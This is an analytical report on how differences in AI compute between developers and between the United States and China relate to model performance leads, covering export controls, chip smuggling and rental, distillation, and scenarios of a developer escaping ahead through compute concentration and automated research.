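All 17 record-setting models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three developers with the highest compute estimates. Companies with far fewer chips have usually trailed the record by more than Meta or SpaceXAI have. France's Mistral released a model in April 2026 that scored 142.5, a level OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier. In July, the best model from Thinking Machines, an American company, was about nine months behind the record. One exception is Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot that scored 157.3 in July. That was higher than any model Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had released by then, but not a record.

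Comparing only the five richest developers can hide much of the effect of compute, because all five had enough to train a competitive model. Once all developers have passed that threshold, other differences between them become more visible.

Some of the association between compute and model quality arises because good models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and such growth helped it rent more chips. A comparison at the end of such a year would show that laboratories with more compute had better models, even if the better models had come first.

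A comparison within one family of models avoids this problem. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the Substack writer tmychow, used eight Llama 3 language models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta's methods probably changed little between them. The analysis fitted benchmark results to compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, then projected how much GPT-4.5 should have gained over GPT-4 from ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as projected.

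Epoch AI's index has the same pattern. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on one day in July 2024, and they scored 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0, from smallest to largest. The largest had 5.8 times as many parameters as the middle one and scored 3.5 points more. If Meta trained both on similar amounts of text, the largest took about 5.8 times as much compute. At that rate, 1.46 times as much training compute, the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic, would add less than one point, and 2.83 times as much would add about two. Each score in the first table has an interval of roughly three points either way, so differences this small wouldn't be visible.

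Compute also limits which experiments a developer can run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 at a smaller scale partly because a larger version would have needed more experiments than the company had time or chips for. Serving customers also takes up compute, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

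AI companies also present compute as an advantage. Mark Zuckerberg promised recruits to Meta's laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and OpenAI told investors that it had a large compute advantage over Anthropic. Both companies had reason to promote themselves, Meta to researchers and OpenAI to investors. Their statements are good evidence that developers believe compute matters, but they don't show how much better a model becomes with more of it.

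### Other differences between the developers

A laboratory's total compute can rise while the compute used to train a finished model falls. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher, although it probably took less compute to train.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which refines the model afterwards. New techniques for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

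GPT-5's saving in compute applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that more compute means better models only if the experiments behind it are left out. Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training was growing quickly and would soon be a large part of the cost.

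The delay between acquiring chips and releasing a model makes it hard to choose which date to measure compute on. Pre-training can take months, and researchers test methods before it starts, so models released in early 2026 relied partly on the chips of mid-2025. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025. Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, so its disadvantage may have been larger when it developed these models than in the December estimates, which would make its results more impressive. The comparison is less clear for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, after Anthropic had added more capacity.

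Better methods can matter more than a moderate advantage in compute. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, the small o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points, the largest of the 17 jumps. Anthropic passed o1-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Google took the record a month later. Rivals thus adopted a major advance in about six months, which helps to explain why their models stayed close in performance even though their compute differed.

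The effect of staff is harder to separate from that of compute. Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 while Meta was directing more chips to its new laboratory. Meta's best score rose by almost 20 points between April 2025 and April 2026, while the record rose by about 14. Either the recruiting or the extra chips could account for Meta's faster progress. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is clearer evidence that method matters. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

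Customers use compute that would otherwise be available for research. Counting only the compute used for research and development narrows OpenAI's lead over Anthropic to a factor of perhaps 1.1 to 1.4. SpaceXAI evidently had chips to spare, since in May 2026 it rented Anthropic a site with almost half as much compute as its own whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Although SpaceXAI was building a larger site at the same time, a shortage of chips seems unlikely to explain its position.

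A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses for each question. OpenAI's Pro models use more per answer than its standard ones, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points higher than GPT-5.5. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Prices are an imperfect guide to computing, but developers with equal scores may still need different amounts of it to achieve them.

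Public scores can leave out a developer's strongest system. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had verified, although TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Epoch AI's data also list an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system that has no index score. If the leader holds back more than its rivals, the true gap is wider than the gap in public scores.

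### What size of advantage fits the results

The delay formula from the growth models gives a rough prediction of how far a laboratory's score should be behind OpenAI's, which can be compared with the actual gap. The predicted gap is the delay in years multiplied by 14 points a year. There are two predictions, one for fourfold yearly growth in effective compute (chips only) and one for 12-fold growth (chips and shared algorithms).

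| Developer | Expected gap, points | Gap when the developer released its best model | Gap at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.5–1 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | 2–4 | 0.8 ahead | 0.8 ahead |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3–6 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 6–11 | 4.1 | 9.6 |

*Gaps compare each developer's best score with the best that OpenAI had released by the same date. Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.*

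A developer looks closest to OpenAI on the day it releases a new model and falls back until its next release, so its typical position is between the last two columns. By that standard, SpaceXAI trailed by about as much as its compute would predict, while Google and Meta trailed by more than theirs would predict. Anthropic did better than expected with Claude Fable 5, but its three previous flagships, released between February and May, were 1.2, 2.6 and 4.0 points behind OpenAI on their release days, which is close to the prediction.

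This agreement gives the growth models some support but doesn't confirm them, because most of the differences between expected and actual gaps are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The results are consistent with an advantage of up to about four months from 1.5 times as much compute, which better methods or a well-timed release could cancel, and roughly three to eight months from 2.8 times as much. These ranges assume that the developers differed only in compute. Compute was responsible for less of the gap if SpaceXAI's methods were worse than OpenAI's, and for more if they were better.

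The comparisons show that the developer with the most chips does not always have the best model. They also make it unlikely that a less than threefold advantage in compute gave a lead of years, since developers with less compute would have needed a similarly large advantage in methods to stay within nine months of the leader. A developer could also recover after falling several points behind, as Google did when it returned to the top of some rankings by November.

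These results do not cover larger advantages. None of the five compute ratios exceeds 2.83, and rivals in this period could adopt a major new method within about six months. A developer with ten times as much compute as any other, or one whose methods stayed private for years, could gain a much longer lead without contradicting them.

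## Compute among states, and what export controls have shown

The compute gap between American and Chinese developers is much larger than the 2.83-fold gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep it wide by controlling exports of AI chips. Chinese models therefore offer some evidence about how long a lead is when the ratio is closer to ten.

### Shares by location, owner and user

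*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) is the usual benchmark for national shares of compute. It found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. China's share appeared to have reached 40 percent in early 2022, but Pilz and co-authors were unsure whether the rise was real or a result of patchy data. According to Epoch AI, Germany, France and Japan had only marginal shares in May 2025, although they have long been strong in scientific supercomputing. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a market note from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union below 5 percent. Its figures for the United States and China match the March 2025 figures, so it probably relies on the same data.

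A newer estimate based on customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 percent of new compute for 2022 to 2024, 72 percent for 2025 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the compute, because its chips were weaker on average.

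All other countries, including the Gulf states, have the remaining 18 percent or so. Some rankings give the Gulf far more. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100e and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. Those totals can't describe chips in operation, because chip makers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. They probably include announced projects.

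| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location | About 75% | About 15% | March 2025 |
| Compute supplied since 2022, by destination | 72% | Just under 10% | June 2026 |
| Compute, by owner | About 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 |

A chip's owner and user can be from different countries, just as a developer can use chips it doesn't own, and the chip can be located in a third country. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. If ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents chips in Malaysia from an American company, Epoch AI counts them as Malaysian by location and American by owner, even though a Chinese company uses them.

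### What Washington barred and later allowed

The export controls come fairly close to an experiment on whether compute limits AI progress. Chinese developers had strong researchers and could read the same papers as their American rivals, and then the US government restricted their access to chips. If compute limits progress, they should have fallen behind by roughly the delay that the growth models predict.

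The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of export controls, because Chinese companies would have bought less compute even without them. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that Goldman Sachs projected China's major technology companies would invest about $102 billion in AI infrastructure and related spending in 2026, against $764 billion for the five American hyperscalers. The controls were also enforced slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises US officials for taking months to act on warnings while chips suited to running finished models continued to reach China.

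The controls bar Nvidia from selling China its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation with the same basic design as the H100 but more memory. A January 2026 rule then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions included a 25 percent tariff, independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

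Very few H200s reached China. By May 2026 the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. The number in China by July was therefore probably in the tens of thousands at most.

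On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and did not say whether it would resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. That is too little to account for the chips in Hong Kong, because it would mean a price of only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales at another time or the reported number of chips is too high.

### Smuggled and rented chips

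Chinese developers got much of their best hardware by other routes. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. One starts from allegations made in 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The other uses the volumes handled by dealers inside China. Smugglers must both obtain and resell every chip, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they overlap substantially. The combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

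Renting abroad has become the larger of the two routes. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. In clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, rented chips provided about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the compute. If nearly all the rented chips are in such clusters, these fractions imply that China had around 6 million H100e in total, with 3.6 million in clusters of that size. At the growth rates used earlier, 6 million would be roughly a tenth of the world's compute.

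An analysis of published models supports the claim that the barred chips matter for frontier work. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found numerical patterns associated with Blackwell chips in the parameters of six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to restrict Chinese companies' rental of compute abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100 equivalents, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. ChinaTalk calculates that each additional tenth of rented compute the rule blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so the rule would have to block a little over half to cause the six-month delay in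 its headline.

That is far from certain. The rule exempts chips that companies use only for commercial recommender systems. The operator of the two largest Malaysian sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, whose main product depends on such a system. Intermediaries have also hidden the true users of chips before, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States for now. Still, the first effects appeared quickly. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent shortly before the rule, after US officials raised concerns. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, postponed releases because it had lost access to rented chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

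### Huawei's output and quality

Chips made in China are harder for Washington to cut off, and Huawei makes the leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The gap is much larger after adjusting for performance. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the estimates, that figure reaches only 6 percent.

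Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Its memory bandwidth is roughly the same, so it compares better when running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and developers probably get a smaller fraction of the chip's theoretical performance.

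High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else. Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory before controls tightened and smuggled in more, and Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of this year's chips use those supplies. Another 750,000 probably use a slower kind of memory. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as China produces in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

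US controls keep advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on processors, out of China. Nvidia's manufacturer can therefore fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as Huawei's can, an advantage that Epoch AI expects to last until at least 2030.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This takes a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200. China can probably supply the power, since it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025 (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*).

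### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American record-holders on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, Epoch AI estimates.

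The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier American ones on cyber tasks. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These figures cover a single field, but developers are less likely to have tuned their models for it than for popular public benchmarks.

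The four-month average lag may make the followers look closer than they usually are. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures could differ if Epoch AI measures the lag only on days when followers release models.

The compute gap alone would predict a longer delay. IFP, as Heffernan reports, estimates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute implies a lead of about 13 months. The delay formula gives the same result if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a rate that includes gains from shared algorithms, and 24 months if only the chips improve. At the 12-fold rate, a seven-fold advantage, close to the customs estimate, gives about nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the 16-fold figure to all AI computing power, but the customs data don't support so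 large a ratio for total supply.

| Estimate of the Chinese or open-weight lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Predicted from 16 times the compute, chips only | 24 |
| Predicted from 16 times the compute, with shared algorithms | 13 |
| Predicted from 7 times the compute, with shared algorithms | 9 |
| Measured on Epoch AI's index, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Measured on Epoch AI's index, open-weight models in 2026 | 4 on average |
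| Measured on cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4–7 |

*Predictions calculated with the delay formula from the growth models.*

At 12-fold yearly growth, a developer with about a quarter of the leader's compute would lag by six and a half months. Chinese developers seem to have considerably less than a quarter of the leader's compute.

### Explanations for the short lag

Published methods can explain only part of the difference. The 13-month prediction already assumes that Chinese developers get every new algorithm as soon as American developers do, so publishing methods can reduce the delay from 24 months to 13, but not to six.

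In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and so gains abilities without repeating the work that produced them. This saves more compute than it used to, because American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Such training takes a lot of compute, and a follower can copy its results through distillation.

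The same article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples. Those examples came from DeepSeek's own larger model, so the result shows how well distillation works, but not how much Chinese developers copy from American models. The main evidence on the scale of copying is Anthropic's claim that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their progress.

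Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, and IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar total, putting Chinese models six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. Besides distillation, it includes stolen secrets, training tasks that suppliers resell cheaply, and efficiency gains that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk draws on IFP's work and all three start from similar measurements of the present lag, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

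Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind the followers are. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with unpublished questions. A US government study in May 2026 found a similar gap. Developers can prepare models for public questions, perhaps without meaning to, by training on similar material.

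If the private tests are right and the relevant compute ratio is seven, the measured lag is about as long as the predicted lag, and there is no difference to attribute to distillation. Both conditions are uncertain because the seven-fold ratio covers all AI compute, not just training, and Ihle's results predate the strongest Chinese models of 2026. Still, distillation may well account for less than the six months that IFP's estimate implies.

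Anthropic says new measures against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The rule on rented chips took effect in the same season, so if the lag grows in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which policy caused it.

### Users served and models running

Lennart Heim, a compute researcher at RAND, argues that the compute gap affects a country's best model less than everything else it does with AI. One training run needs only a small part of a country's chips, so even a restricted industry can usually assemble enough for it, but then has fewer left for experiments and customers. In early 2025 he predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably equal American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total capacity.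 Chinese models did not catch up that year, at least on Epoch AI's index.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue is only a rough guide to capacity, though, because Chinese developers charge low prices and give many of their models away. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many in a week. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and Minimax combined.

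Usage figures can mislead in the other direction. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to different models, were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so much of that usage may have run on American chips. A recommended setup for Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses at least 64 American chips.

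The number of models a country can run will matter more if AI systems take over research. A gap in that number now mainly affects customers, but it could then also affect the pace of progress.

Copying may also limit how far a follower can go. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet reported that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. American models have set the records for nearly four years, and the lag has stayed between four and 14 months. Although the lag is short, this looks more like a stable lead than parity.

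### Two readings of the controls

Anthropic argues for tighter controls in *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* (May 2026). It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models, and that action against both might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead is close to what a 16-fold compute ratio predicts when developers share algorithms. A 24-month lead would require either that Chinese developers gain nothing from new American methods or that the ratio rise to about 144, assuming 12-fold yearly growth. Chip controls can't stop people from publishing papers or changing jobs, so 24 months seems optimistic. Anthropic also competes with cheaper Chinese models and would benefit from the policy.

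The case for export controls doesn't depend on a lead that long. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American export decisions will therefore affect China's compute supply over the next few years more than anything Huawei does.

Critics expect export controls to create the competitor they are meant to hold back. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that a 2025 rule limiting chip sales to many countries might lead those countries to turn to a rival set of chips, software and open models led by China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. DeepSeek is rewriting its software for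 Huawei's chips, and Chinese regulators have reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips.

So far, substitution has changed what Chinese companies want to buy, or what their government lets them buy, much more than how much compute they have. Huawei nearly doubled its output in a year and still makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of H200s suggests that relaxing the controls would not reverse substitution. Critics may be right about the 2030s, when Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically and Chinese memory makers should be producing far more. Epoch AI already expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, although Nvidia will also get more computing out of each unit of memory.

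### What governments can pool or requisition

A government could also change the ratio by combining the compute inside its borders. In the United States, the main legal instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose powers expire unless Congress renews them. It lets a president require companies to fulfil government orders for national defence before any others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could therefore try to put a government project ahead of a cloud company's other customers without taking ownership of any chips. The act originally let the government requisition property too, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act more narrowly, in an order that required developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

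Governments can also control who uses a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. Stronger powers have also been proposed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) mentions emergency orders in grave circumstances among the options already before American policymakers.

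China's government has more direct influence over where companies build and what they buy. Its programme to move computing to the energy-rich west aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025, according to Hanso (2025). The country had 633 large data centres in 2023. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 also lets the state requisition civilian property after it declares a mobilisation. But directing investment is much easier than merging existing sites, because chips in hundreds of buildings can't easily work on one training run, and software written for Nvidia's chips needs rewriting for Huawei's.

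A state can normally seize only what is on its territory. ChinaTalk's estimates imply roughly 3.6 million H100e for Chinese frontier training, but Chinese companies rent 1.2 million of those abroad, so Beijing could seize only about 2.4 million. OpenAI would have more than 5 million by the end of 2026 if it tripled its compute during the year. If Beijing took every AI chip in the country, including those in small clusters, it would have nearly 5 million. Pooling could bring China close to the largest American developer, but not to the American industry as a whole. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly expects the United States to stay ahead through 2027 even if China centralises almost all its compute and the United States centralises hardly any.

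## Scenarios: whether exclusive access to compute could sustain an escape

American developers have had perhaps 7 to 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, but their lead has still been only months. This fits the growth models, in which a constant ratio of compute usually gives a constant lead. To escape, the leader must either keep increasing its share of the world's compute or keep its lead long enough to reach a decisive capability, one that lets it dominate its rivals before they can respond.

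Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry prediction that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". The leader could use its revenue to buy a growing share of each year's new chips, use its compute to run more automated researchers than anyone else, or prevent its rivals from getting compute.

### How growth dilutes a share

If the world's stock of AI compute triples in a year, roughly as it did in 2025, a company that starts with 25 percent of it and buys no more will end the year with 8 percent. Google owned about 25 percent at the end of 2025.

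To end the year with 50 percent, it needs 1.5 times the whole original stock. It already has 0.25, so it must acquire another 1.25. Chip makers add 2 during the year, so the company must take 62.5 percent of all new chips. In general, a company that starts with share s₀ and wants share s after the stock has grown by a factor of G must take this fraction of the new chips:

(sG − s₀) / (G − 1)

| Growth of the world's stock in a year | Share of a 25% holder that buys nothing | Fraction of new chips it needs to reach 50% |
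|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 18% | More than all of them |
| 2-fold | 12.5% | 75% |
| 3-fold | 8% | 62.5% |

*The calculation ignores chips that wear out or go out of use.*

Over time, a company's share of the chip stock approaches its share of new purchases. If the total stock tripled each year and a company holding 25 percent of it bought half of all new chips, its share would rise to 42 percent after one year and 47 percent after two, but would never quite reach half. When the stock grows fast, a leader that stops buying can therefore lose its lead quickly, and a determined buyer has a chance to overtake. When the stock grows slowly, shares rise and fall slowly.

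If we start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 62.5 percent of a year's new chips would be 25 million H100e. At the prices that Anthropic's lenders paid for chips and buildings, these would cost about $950 billion, more than the hyperscalers' projected capital spending for 2026. Google would pay less because it designs its own chips, but no company has spent close to that in a year.

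### Revenue that buys more chips

A developer with more compute can train a better model, win customers and spend their payments on more chips than its rivals can afford. Its relative lead grows only if an advantage in compute produces a more than proportional advantage in spending. Suppose a developer with r times its rival's compute can buy r^e times as many chips as its rival in the next round, and the new chips soon far outnumber the old. Over five rounds, a compute ratio of 1.5 grows to 2.7 if e is 1.2, but shrinks to 1.1 if e is 0.8.

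Recent evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic points to the lower value. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025 but only about 1.3 times as much in late 2026, because Anthropic's revenue grew quickly. By May 2026 that revenue was approaching $45 billion a year, about five times its level at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is only one pair of companies, which isn't enough to establish a rule.

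The same growth could still concentrate compute in the two companies together. Epoch AI supposes that they start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. The dilution formula gives the purchases this would require.

| Year | Joint share at the start | Fraction of the year's new chips | Joint share at the end |
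|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |

*Calculated from Epoch AI's growth rates.*

The trend could not continue for a sixth year, because the pair would need more chips than the world produced. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and doubts that the companies can keep growing so fast. Two years of data don't establish a trend, and cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining compute to other customers. Spending on AI chips and data centres was also approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and used up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction.

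Tripling the world's stock of compute every year would be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so adding three times as much compute as the year before means spending about 2.3 times as much. If spending started at $1 trillion, it would reach about $28 trillion in the fifth year, nearly a quarter of today's world output. If everyone's compute grew more slowly, the pair's share would still follow the same path, as long as their compute grew a third faster than the world's.

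Even then, the 80 percent would belong to two companies. If they split it evenly, they would escape from everyone else but stay level with each other.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes a smaller share of compute for its runaway leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose competitors start three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures blog that strong returns to scale would make it hard for small developers to compete with giant data centres, so his group's war games usually have one leader and a handful of close followers.

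The scenario's figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The world's stock of compute grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company, for which Dean uses OpenAI as a stand-in, goes from 5 percent of the total at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. At that point Google's AI development has 16 percent and Anthropic has 11 percent, which together is more than the leader has. China's share stays at about 12 or 13 percent.

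The leading company in Dean's scenario pays for its growing share of compute mainly from revenue, which rises from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, while its yearly compute costs rise from $6 billion to $100 billion. Dean assumed a 9 percent share around the end of 2025, which is close to the estimate for OpenAI, whose 1.74 million H100 equivalents were just under 9 percent of all the AI compute sold by then.

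### Compute that runs automated researchers

OpenBrain's lead grows mainly because it uses AI to do research. In Dean's scenario for the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain runs about 600,000 copies of its models as researchers on only 6 percent of its compute and uses another 35 percent for experiments. Dean doesn't give the researchers more compute because that would leave too few chips to test their ideas.

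In Dean's tables, AI research runs at four times its unaided speed in the first quarter of 2027, 50 times in the third and 2,000 times in the fourth. At 50 times, a competitor three months behind lacks more than 12 years of ordinary progress. OpenBrain's lead therefore depends far more on the assumed speed than on its share of compute. AI 2027 says that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

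In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli examines whether such an acceleration is possible on fixed hardware. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research each unit of compute can do on those tasks. Research needs every kind of task, so if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of automated labour has to cover more tasks while new ideas get harder to find.

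An explosion with fixed chips and staff therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must exceed 1.

He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

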